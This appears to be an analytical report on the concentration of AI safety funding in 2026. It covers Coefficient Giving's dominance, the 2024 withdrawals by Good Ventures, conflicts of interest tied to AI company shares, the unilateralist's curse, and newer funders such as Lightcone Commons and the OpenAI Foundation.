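Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a discussion site where people were arguing about AI risk long before most of today's funders existed, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. When FTX failed, Lightcone had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts. It had no money left by early 2023, after paying for renovations, and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. The FTX estate sought to recover about $5 million spent on a conference venue, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Chasing $5M Spent on 'Right-Wing' Conference Venue*. Lightcone had tried to raise money specifically to repay FTX's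 creditors, but Coefficient Giving turned down its request for some of it.

Coefficient Giving invited groups that had lost FTX grants to apply, and it was the only funder large enough to replace much of the missing money. It also paused most of its new grants for long-term causes for some weeks while it rethought its standards, so people who had never dealt with FTX also had to wait. Its support left the surviving groups more dependent on one funder than they had been before FTX arrived. Moskovitz later wrote that FTX had made a wider range of funders seem to be on its way, and that he became fixated on the problem again once FTX was gone.

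Good Ventures is unlikely to fail its grantees in the same way FTX did. FTX's promises depended on a company staying solvent, and the company turned out to be a fraud. Good Ventures already holds its money for charity, and neither Moskovitz nor his creditors can simply take it back. But FTX's grantees were also vulnerable because they had planned their hiring around a funder that had been giving for less than a year. They would have been in trouble even if it had only changed its mind.

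### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, which had made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. He also called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

The donors never published a full list of what they were leaving. Todd put together the categories that mattered most for AI safety:

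- many think tanks that lean Republican, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- questions that would remain even if AI systems did what people wanted, such as whether those systems can suffer and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, a movement that tries to improve human reasoning and grew up around LessWrong, including Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
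- programmes that introduce secondary school students to these subjects, such as Non-trivial

Good Ventures attributed the decision to a shortage of attention. It said that expanding into so many areas had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted fewer strategies that they believed in more. It also said that the decision was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work, and that Good Ventures had made it rather than Coefficient Giving's staff.

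Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave a less flattering explanation in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. By Habryka's account, Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around the middle of 2023 or early 2024, and Coefficient Giving's staff could then fund only projects that were obviously safe for the donors' reputation, because they had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions. Telleen-Lawton warns in a post about the episode, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, that the episode is pretty one-sided. Both interviewers also have ties to Lightcone Commons, one of Habryka's projects. This year Van Nostrand is an evaluator for it and Telleen-Lawton is one of its donors.

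Moskovitz had replied to similar criticism on the EA Forum. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a name for what he was trying to avoid, because each unusual grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He wrote that he wanted "agency over our grants", and said elsewhere in the discussion that he was tired of learning he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. It is reasonable for a donor to want that. In both accounts, some good projects lost funding for reasons other than the good they did.

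Todd guessed that organisations in these and a few other neglected categories had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, they had to do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as other groups to get funded. The fund raised its budget to more than $19 million, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, but still couldn't fill every funding gap.

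Lightcone's troubles with Coefficient Giving had started earlier. In 2023 it received two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and some exploratory work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023). The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. The 2024 decision then ruled out further funding for LessWrong too. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes Lightcone as saying that two of its three biggest funders had disappeared and only the Survival and Flourishing Fund remained. Lightcone also said that, as far as Habryka knew, most of the Coefficient Giving staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding.

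If that is right, the usual advice to a struggling grantee, to make a better case to the grantmaker, would have been useless because the grantmakers already agreed. It also means that Coefficient Giving's many careful investigators protect less against a single person's judgement than one would expect from their number, at least on subjects the donors care about.

Groups outside the named categories had to guess where the limits were. Moskovitz said he wouldn't explain individual decisions, because people used each new detail to start another argument. He accepted that his choices had had a chilling effect on others, said this wasn't his intention, and offered to reduce it where he could. But grantees who don't know the rule will tend to avoid anything that might break it, so a withdrawal of under 5% could have changed the plans of many groups that lost no funding.

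Moskovitz also argued that his power over Coefficient Giving came from its lack of other donors, not its formal structure, which supports Lewars's test. He offered to leave its board, but Good Ventures would still make one of the most important decisions, whether to pay, and only another donor could change that.

Several of the exits have since been partly reversed. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on the moral status of AI systems, and more right-of-centre AI policy, case by case. Lightcone continued with support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and public appeals. In a December 2025 appeal, it attributed the cuts by institutional funders to political constraints rather than doubts about its work, according to Longterm Wiki. Lightcone had seemed permanently shut out, but in 2026 Moskovitz put about $5 million into the first round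 of Lightcone Commons. Manifund lists the platform's standard fee as 3% on top of each grant, plus 2% for the evaluators, so his contribution would bring Lightcone roughly $150,000.

Lightcone therefore only just passed the test, and it needed two years of emergency fundraising. It had advantages that most groups lack, including a well-known website whose readers could donate. A policy group with no public following might have closed within months.

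### If AI shares fall

Several of the field's donors could also lose money at the same time, because the OpenAI Foundation, Macroscopic and, through Meta, Moskovitz all have wealth tied to AI. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a guide for philanthropists, argues that many people who hold AI shares take their risks in the wrong place, because they keep their wealth in a single stock while insisting on charities with the most rigorous evidence behind them.

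Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is becoming tied to those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood, which investigated OpenAI's agents while it depended on Coefficient Giving's funding. Lewars makes a related complaint about Coefficient Giving and GiveWell in *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. He expects the gift to do a lot of good, but thinks it leaves the two largest funders in effective altruism exposed to the same volatile source of money.

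A small example of what a crash could do came in 2022, when Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value and Coefficient Giving cut that year's planned support for GiveWell's recommended charities by 30%, from $500 million to $350 million. The table applies a 30% cut, and others whose sizes are invented, to the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects the main funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

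| Cuts | Money lost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic halve their giving | $175 million | 9% |
| The same, and Coefficient Giving cuts by 30% | $475 million | 26% |
| The same, but Coefficient Giving halves its giving | $675 million | 36% |

The result of a crash again depends mostly on Coefficient Giving, whose donors could afford to carry on. Moskovitz and Good Ventures had about $21 billion between them in late 2025. If that halved, it could still pay for $1 billion a year of AI safety work for ten years, though for nothing else. Moskovitz and his wife also want to give most of their money away quickly. Whether they kept funding this work after a crash would depend more on their willingness than their ability, and they chose to make cuts in 2022.

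Grantees with long grants would have some time to adjust. Redwood's runs for two years and Epoch AI's for three, so a crash next spring would hurt them later than a group waiting for a renewal that month. The AI companies might cut their own safety teams in the same year, and those staff would look for jobs at nonprofits just as the nonprofits stopped hiring. But a crash that severe might also slow the building of more powerful AI, which would make safety work a little less urgent. It's hard to know how far that would make up for the lost money.

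### How priorities shape research

A dominant funder can change a field's research by choosing which subjects to pay for, without telling any researcher what to conclude. In October 2024, a LessWrong user called 22tom counted about $28 million for technical AI safety that year in Coefficient Giving's grants database. About 68% of it was for evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI models can do. Excluding those grants, technical funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

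When one funder supplies most of the money, a change in what it funds affects nearly everyone in the field. For example, a young researcher choosing between testing models and studying their internal workings would notice which of the two offered paid work.

But the shift toward evaluations seems to have been less deliberate than it looks from the grant figures. In late 2023 Coefficient Giving opened a public call for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, and many of its 2024 grants came from that call. It had very few people making technical grants, partly because it had trouble hiring them, as Favaloro told a critic. With so few grantmakers, one call was enough to tilt the whole portfolio. Interpretability researchers who couldn't get a grant in 2024 were affected the same way whether the cause was a theory about evaluations or a shortage of staff.

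Coefficient Giving has since broadened its funding. Its 2025 call for technical research was much broader than the call for benchmarks and was motivated by the concern that AI systems might pursue goals their developers never intended. The three largest grants it has described this year also support different kinds of work.

| Grantee | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Up to $160 million | Theory and careful experiments on getting AI systems to do what people intend |
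| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Keeping AI systems under control even if they are trying to deceive people |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Benchmarks, data on AI progress and the economics of AI |

Only Epoch AI's work is mainly measurement, and it accounts for about 23% of the money in the table, compared with 68% for evaluations in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the table covers only three grants that Coefficient Giving chose to advertise. Epoch AI's grant is also more than double everything Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, so the funder has hardly lost interest in measurement, but its funding for other subjects grew faster.

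The new mixture has its own risk. Resolution's award is more than five times the $28 million that 22tom counted for all technical AI safety in 2024. The field will have gained several years if Resolution's mathematical approach works, but if it doesn't, dozens of able people will have spent those years on it. Some of them would have worked on something else if the money had come in smaller grants from funders who disagreed.

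A dominant funder's beliefs about AI timelines also affect which projects get funded. Last year, Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving that works only on what to do if AI transforms the world within the next few years. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, says her own estimates have moved toward shorter timelines. The other AI teams fund work suited to a range of timelines, so a slow project can still get a grant, but a researcher with an eight-year plan would benefit from knowing which team is reviewing it.

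Some subjects depend almost entirely on the smaller funders. In 2024 Todd gave the example of agent foundations, the mathematical study of how any goal-directed system would reason. Most of this work fell below Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. Todd added that Coefficient Giving could be wrong and that some of the work might deserve money anyway, but researchers can hardly show this without being paid to do the research.

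### Shares in AI companies

A funder that pays for the scrutiny of AI companies has a conflict of interest if it also owns shares in them. Moskovitz and Tuna have had this conflict since they invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Their shares have become very valuable. An estimate of $500 million dates from November 2025, so it is a poor guide to what the shares are worth now. Moskovitz and Tuna also gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, but that gift left them with no stake in the company, according to Forbes India.

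Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, so they can no longer get richer from it. But Tuna said that any significant return would go back into philanthropy, so a higher Anthropic share price still means more money for causes the couple choose. If a grantee proposed a law that would halve Anthropic's profits and it passed, the couple would lose no money of their own, but their future giving might shrink.

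Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies that work on AI or biosecurity, usually because a company can do a job that a nonprofit can't. On 22 October 2026, it announced a stricter rule for newer investments. By default, it and Good Ventures will now donate all their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys mosquito nets. Manifund reports that the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect. According to the Against Malaria Foundation, Coefficient Giving is planning on several hundred million dollars' worth of such investments by late 2027, but nobody can be sure how much the shares will sell for.

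This is a much cleaner break than the nonprofit vehicle because somebody else decides how to spend the proceeds, but it isn't quite complete. In August Coefficient Giving also gave the same charity $212 million in cash, as part of a $276 million grant with GiveWell for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the donated shares did very well, the charity would need less of Coefficient Giving's cash, which could then be spent elsewhere. That incentive is faint compared with owning the shares, and the same objection would apply to almost any large charity. Moskovitz's older stake in Anthropic doesn't appear in Manifund's description of the rule, which would be more reassuring if it covered that stake too.

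Coefficient Giving's conflict of interest policy forbids staff to trade shares in any company on a restricted list or to trade on confidential information, but they may hold index funds.

A harder conflict may come from new donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and as likely to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Rules about share ownership would not help much, because a grantmaker with no shares could still hesitate to fund a group campaigning against the employer of next year's largest donor. Berger told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", referring to the AI companies, and the same caution seems to apply to their shareholders funding watchdogs.

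### Political attacks

When one funder pays for most of a field, the field's opponents can attack all of it by attacking the funder. David Sacks and the Bull Moose Project both did this by citing totals of the network's grants.

Some of the attacks on Coefficient Giving have nothing to do with AI. In February 2026 Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* covered its old grants for criminal justice reform. The largest recipient, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, got $11.75 million in three grants between 2016 and 2018. JustLeadershipUSA, whose president had called for defunding the police, got $4.44 million. Curtis Schube of the Center to Advance Security in America accused the funder of quietly paying for "all kinds of radical projects". A spokesperson for the funder replied that the grants were meant to improve public safety, reduce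 government spending and keep families together, and that it had stopped making them in 2021. It had passed the programme to a separate organisation, Just Impact.

Those grants can cause trouble for an AI safety group even though they have no bearing on the quality of its work. A group that wants to persuade a Republican senator to support testing of AI models will find it harder if an opponent can say that its funders also paid for campaigns against the police. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website, also describes Moskovitz and Tuna as notable supporters of Democratic candidates. The group can answer that it has never had anything to do with policing, but it would have an easier time if half of its money came from somebody else.

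The attacks can also change what the funder is willing to pay for. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz gave his anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work as an example of a burden he was willing to bear because he believed in the cause. He was less willing to bear such burdens for causes he felt unsure about. So a hostile article about one grant could make the next unusual grant less likely, even if its subject was completely different. With several large funders, the most exposed one could leave a controversial project to the others. Todd noted in 2024 that more than 20 think tanks outside the US were probably already in a similar position, because they didn't want to seem steered by an American organisation.

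This concentration also makes it harder to find disinterested writing about AI safety funding. Transformer and 80,000 Hours both depend mainly on Coefficient Giving, and a former Coefficient Giving employee wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to AI safety grantmaking. Both publications disclose the connection, and Transformer's critical articles about the field's insularity suggest that its funder doesn't punish criticism. But critics without such ties often have interests too. Sacks and the Bull Moose Project had political reasons for their criticism, and Habryka had recently lost a grant.

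## Whether more funders would spread the decisions

Jack Lewars argues that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. Both arrangements would give away the same amount, so the benefit must come from having a second set of people who can approve a grant. A group that one organisation misjudged could still get money from the other. The two would also decide at different times of year, and one could support work that the other can't or won't fund, such as lobbying.

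Lewars uses Warren Buffett as a cautionary example. In 2006 Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own foundation, and people praised the choice as modest and efficient. Lewars thinks a separate foundation of similar size would have brought in different views and left global health less exposed to one organisation's mistakes. Buffett has since dropped the Gates Foundation from his planned bequests and, this year, from his mid-year gifts. This shows that a donor can change his mind about a grantmaker, but it doesn't show that a second foundation would have done more good with the money.

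Lewars also doubts that the existing organisations could spend the money that may be coming. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together moved about $1.4 billion in 2025, with some overlap. He is sceptical of any large organisation that says it can more than double in a year. Coefficient Giving is on course to more than double its AI safety grantmaking this year, but partly by making a few very large grants, so even more money depends on a few judgements.

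Lewars accepts that new funders would have drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new organisation may hire them away from an existing one. This has already happened on a small scale. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, according to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences had named no successor and had announced no winners from its three AI safety calls of 2026, although it was due to decide two of them in the summer. The delay may have causes other than his departure.

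Two funders also duplicate work. A Coefficient Giving investigation takes about 20 hours of a group's time, and an equally thorough second funder would ask for another 20. Sometimes two funders each make a large grant for the same budget because neither knew about the other.

New grantmakers will probably also make worse grants at first. Lewars regards this as a short-term drawback of a long-term improvement. That trade-off would be good in most of philanthropy, but it is less clearly good in AI safety, where many donors expect the most important decisions within a few years. A foundation that needs three years to become good at grantmaking might be ready too late. Lewars proposes expanding funds that already distribute tens of millions of dollars a year, which avoids some of the delay.

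### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection is that adding funders raises the chance that one of them will pay for something harmful. Philosophers call this problem, which arises when many people can each act alone, the unilateralist's curse. For example, an AI safety project might publish a technique that helps people strip the safeguards from a model. Even if fourteen funders saw the danger and refused, a fifteenth who missed it could still fund the project.

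Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of backing a particular harmful project, and each decides independently. The chance that all *n* funders refuse is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The same arithmetic favours good projects. If each funder has a 40% chance of missing a good one, the chance that they all miss it is 0.4ⁿ.

| Number of funders | Someone backs the harmful project | Everyone misses the good project |
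|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 15 | 79% | About one in a million |

The calculation uses invented percentages and assumes that any one funder could pay for the whole project, but it shows why the number of funders matters so much. With 100 good projects and 10 harmful ones, going from one funder to two gets 24 more good projects and about one more harmful project funded. That is worth doing unless a harmful project does more than 27 times as much damage as a good project does good. Going from five funders to fifteen gets only one more good project funded, along with almost four more harmful ones.

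Lewars expects that fewer than fifteen organisations could be peers of Coefficient Giving, because there isn't enough money for a hundred. He says this makes the curse manageable, though in the table most of the damage has already happened by fifteen funders. The table supports his preference for a few large funders over one, but it gives little support for having many more than five.

He is more convincing when he says that having a single funder wouldn't solve the problem. Nobody outside can overrule that funder when it makes a mistake. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", which introduced the curse, suggests that people who could act alone should share information and give weight to what the others think. It doesn't recommend putting one person in charge.

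A simple version of that advice is for five funders to agree that a risky project needs support from at least two of them. With the same invented percentages, a harmful project is funded 8% of the time and a good one goes unfunded 9% of the time, so the five do better than a single funder on both counts. If they required a majority, harmful projects would be funded only 1% of the time, but 32% of good ones would go unfunded. Requiring a second opinion for every small grant would be slow and pointless, but it seems an easy precaution for the few projects that could do serious harm.

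### When funders share staff and opinions

The funders are connected to one another, though these calculations treat them as unconnected. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh, a part-time adviser to the Transformative AI Fund, is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons too. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Funders also ask the same people for references, and an endorsement from one funder can help a group with the next.

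Suppose that half of the time all the funders follow one shared opinion, and the other half they judge separately. Five funders would then back the harmful project 25% of the time instead of 41%, and would all miss the good one 21% of the time instead of 1%. Shared opinions weaken the curse, but they remove much more of the benefit of having several funders. Adding ten more funders would hardly help the good project, because they would all miss it whenever the shared opinion was wrong. The chance of missing it could never fall below 20%, however many funders there were.

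The advice to compare notes can therefore make funders' decisions less independent. Funders avoid a mistake when they warn one another that a project could leak dangerous information. But if they also share that they weren't impressed by the founder, an applicant who had one bad interview may lose five funders instead of one. Funders would stay more independent if they shared facts and warnings but kept their verdicts private until everyone had decided, although this would be hard to keep up in such a small field.

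A new funder is most useful when it brings in people who know different applicants and disagree with the existing grantmakers. Lewars points out that about 260,000 aid professionals recently lost their jobs, so a new foundation needn't recruit from effective altruism. Most know little about AI, but they do know how to investigate an organisation and notice when its budget makes no sense.

### What the newer arrangements add

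Some changes in the past two years have brought in money, some have brought in new decision-makers, and some have given people the funders don't know another place to apply, but few have done all three.

| Arrangement | New money | New decision-makers | New way in for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's advice to other donors | Yes | The donors, but the same staff find the grants | No |
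| Manifund's regranting | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Probably some | A few | Yes |
| Longview Philanthropy | Yes | Yes | Only during occasional calls |
| Astralis Foundation | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transformative AI Fund in place of the Long-Term Future Fund | Very little so far | One full-time head | One form replaced another |

Coefficient Giving itself wants more donors in the field, and in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) it admits to blind spots. Its staff were slow to act on their view that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and they were glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making its own grants in the meantime. Coefficient Giving also argues that a policy group may need a particular kind of donor. For example, a conservative think tank is more persuasive with money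 from recognisable conservatives, and a group working on European law is better off with European funders.

By October 2025 Coefficient Giving's partnerships team was advising more than 20 donors on AI safety. It believed it could typically offer them grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants that Good Ventures was making. This is plausible, because Good Ventures' marginal grants go to the weakest projects it is willing to fund, while there are some strong projects it won't fund. But the estimate comes from the organisation that wants to advise those donors, and it predates both the recent jump in spending and Good Ventures' partial return to some of the subjects it had dropped. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving appointed Joe Huston to expand the advisory work.

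Outside donors can also increase Coefficient Giving's own spending. Many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. A group that caps Coefficient Giving at half of its budget can accept another dollar from it for each dollar raised elsewhere. The outside money makes the group's funding more secure, and it means another donor has also judged the group worth funding. But that judgment is only partly independent if the donor relied on Coefficient Giving's advice.

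Longview and Astralis add more independence. Coefficient Giving describes Longview as an independent adviser, and Longview's private Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. But neither Longview nor Astralis normally lets groups it doesn't know make the first approach. Longview is also closing its public fund, which raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $700 each. The closure gives small donors one fewer option, though the fund was too small to change who makes the field's main decisions.

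The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund matters more to applicants. The fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, often to individuals, but had already slowed to 20 in 2025. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics. Of the roughly $3.7 million left, they set aside $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and gave the rest to the Transformative AI Fund. Several managers plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which means many of the same people will still be choosing grants. By 1 November the Transformative AI Fund had published no grants, but it was less than three months old.

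### Regranting

Regranting creates decision-makers much faster than founding a new organisation does. The grants are small, averaging about $15,000 at Manifund. A regrantor can back somebody within days, before a larger funder would look at the project. People the regrantors don't know can also post public proposals for all of them to read. Manifund's newest regranting programme, the Falcon Fund, has $500,000 for grants of mostly $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week. Marcus Abramovitch, who runs it, had made five grants worth $140,000 by late September.

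Regrantors also know many of the same people. Five of them funded Forethought. It may well have deserved the money, but regranting is meant to produce unusual choices, so it is slightly worrying when several regrantors make the same one.

Regranting is the arrangement most exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because a regrantor can make a grant without anyone else's agreement. The FTX Future Fund used regrantors in 2022. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) wrote that the field might be returning to "freewheeling regranting" and asked which grants had done the most harm. He set aside FTX's fraud and asked what the grantmakers themselves had got wrong.

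Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, also asked what the platform could fund to make things go better this time. In the discussion, he wanted a way to report bad behaviour that would also consider its effects on the wider field, but didn't know how to keep it from frightening people into silence. Austin Chen suggested an "AI safety court" to judge allegations on behalf of events, offices and admissions programmes. Such a court might stop a dishonest applicant moving from one regrantor to the next. But it would also be another central body whose mistakes everyone copied, so it could undo some of the independence regranting is supposed to create.

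### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, is meant to let many donors and evaluators work together without merging into one funder. It builds on the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process. Each evaluator ranks projects and specifies how much each should get before money goes to the next. A donor can rank projects in the same way, or rank evaluators and let them choose.

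When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose Ana has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while Ben has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, so Ana pays about $66,700 and Ben $33,300. Ben then pays the last $50,000 alone. Lightcone Commons presents this as an answer to a common problem in philanthropy, where everyone wants to give last and save money for projects only they care about.

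As in the S-process, donors can gain by understating their interest. If Ana pretends not to like the project, Ben pays the whole $150,000 and Ana keeps $66,700 for something else. Donors can see the applications and almost all the evaluations, and each must approve the final list, so a donor who did this in every round would probably get caught. After approving the list, donors have two months to pay, and anyone who doesn't can't take part again.

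Donors don't have to promise anything in advance, and the time they need depends on how much they delegate. Habryka estimates two or three hours for a donor who brings a trusted evaluator, ten for one who chooses among the existing evaluators, and fifty for one who picks the projects personally. Most donors will presumably prefer to spend closer to three hours than fifty, so the evaluators will make most of the decisions.

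The platform had fifteen confirmed evaluators on 1 November. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Richard Ngo, an AI researcher; and Stuart Buck, who works on improving scientific research. At least six of the fifteen have also evaluated or managed grants for other funders in the field: Habryka, Lundin, Parikh, Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander. The platform has therefore given more people influence over large sums, but many of its evaluators already had some influence over such sums.

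The evaluators' 2% fee on $45 million would come to at most $900,000, or an average of $60,000 each, since large donors pay a lower rate. The fee is a sensible way to attract good people to part-time work, but evaluators earn more if they win a donor's trust and nothing if they advise the donor to keep the money for a better round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea and disclosed that he would be one of its evaluators.

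No donor or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to use the same system, and a veto would let the most cautious or most easily offended participant control it. Without a veto, the unilateralist's curse applies. The 79% figure for fifteen funders would be much too high here, because an evaluator also needs a donor's trust and the others can argue against a bad idea. But the project still gets funded if those arguments fail.

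For applicants, the platform is a clear improvement on applying to each funder separately. In Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applicants describe the project, what the money would pay for and who is involved, and give some logistical details. Individuals and companies from any country can apply and can update their applications later, though Habryka warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied, and the platform has imported applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund.

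A stranger also doesn't need a Speculation Grant to enter a round, whereas nearly all applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund do in practice. But Habryka dropped the requirement that evaluators look at every application, so someone with no contacts can now enter more easily but may have their application go unread. Lightcone's earlier programme had already treated knowing applicants as a qualification for evaluators. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes about five evaluators chosen for their general reasoning and for "networks including applicants/references".

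Habryka expected the first round to be $15 million to $25 million at launch, but the expected total later grew to $45 million. Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, two anonymous donors promised at least $5 million between them at the start, and that money may be new to the field. The source of much of the later growth isn't public.

By mid-November Lightcone Commons had settled the grants and announced a report on the round. Manifold Markets, a prediction market where Chen used to work, had already announced on 1 November that it would receive $275,000. Manifold is not a typical AI safety laboratory, but these funders already knew it. The next round closes in mid-December, and Habryka hopes to run one every month. Monthly rounds would help small groups more than another few million dollars would, since a group that misses one could apply again before its savings ran out.

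### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could be the largest new source of AI safety money that doesn't come from Moskovitz or Tallinn. It plans to invest more than $1 billion over a year across all its programmes, which also cover disease research and civil society. By late September 2026 it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. It is unclear from these totals how much will go to AI safety.

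The foundation's AI resilience team had only three publicly named members. If it gives the $250 million that Manifund expects this year, that would be about $83 million per named member, compared with $23 million per member of Coefficient Giving's AI teams. A very small group will decide on these grants until the foundation fills its vacancies, which include a programme officer for the safety of AI models.

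Those people are independent of Coefficient Giving but not very independent of OpenAI, since Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the team, co-founded the company. Their ties to OpenAI matter little for a grant to protect hospitals from cyberattacks, but a group investigating OpenAI, as Redwood did, would still need money from somebody else.

### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

Even larger sums might come from Anthropic, which listed its shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 that day and that the company raised more than $107 billion, including private sales.

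The founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion at the company's February valuation, by Transformer's estimate, and $112 billion at the offer price. It roughly tripled in nine months because the company's value rose, and it could shrink just as fast. In October, Chen asked advisers how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. According to Chen, one adviser thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than the 10% estimate the adviser reported from Anthropic's model Claude.

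Anthropic and its staff have made separate promises. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, summarising a TechCrunch report, breaks them down as follows.

| Source | Estimated value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | About $80 billion | The fund |
| Shares that employees have pledged | About $23 billion | Each employee |
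| Anthropic's matching gifts | About $53 billion | Probably the employee whose gift Anthropic matches |

Anthropic matches long-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' one to one. An early employee who pledges $1 million could therefore bring $4 million to a charity. Adding the founders' $112 billion to the table might count some shares twice, because the founders are also employees.

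Very little of this could reach charities before the end of 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders can't freely sell for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year. Ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion before tax, in the offering. That is slightly more than the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, but the founders don't seem to have said what they will do with the money.

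By early December, nobody seems to have published a total for what the founders and staff had given. The publicly known gifts weren't for AI safety. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, and the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. KSL reports that the US Treasury Secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to a savings programme for American children. Some employees may move shares into donor-advised funds, where the money counts as a donation immediately but can sit for years before a charity receives it.

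Much of the later giving will probably go to causes that effective altruists favour. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest this, and nearly 30 Anthropic staff registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Groups that want to stop or slow AI development, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are unlikely to get much of the money, according to Transformer.

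Nonprofits that check AI companies' safety claims could face a conflict of interest if they take money from those companies' employees. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the groups that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could refuse their money, but would then have to find a donor of similar size elsewhere.

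How much these gifts would spread the decisions depends on how the donors organise themselves. Suppose the founders gave a tenth of their $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, which is $1.12 billion a year, while everyone else kept giving at the 2026 rate. The table shows how the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, now about 3,300, would change.

| Where the founders' $1.12 billion a year goes | Coefficient Giving's share | Index |
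|---|---|---|
| All through Coefficient Giving | 71% | 5,200 |
| One new grantmaker | 34% | 2,700 |
| Seven new grantmakers, one for each founder | 34% | 1,500 |

The same money could make the field about as concentrated as it was in 2025, or bring it below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. According to KSL, Alexander Berger has said that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but he doesn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

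The founders will still need help choosing grants, and so will thousands of newly rich employees with full-time jobs. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that knowing the advisers who plan these donors' giving might matter more than knowing the donors. If all seven founders set up their own foundations but took their recommendations from Coefficient Giving, the index would fall to 1,500, but its staff would still find most of the grants.
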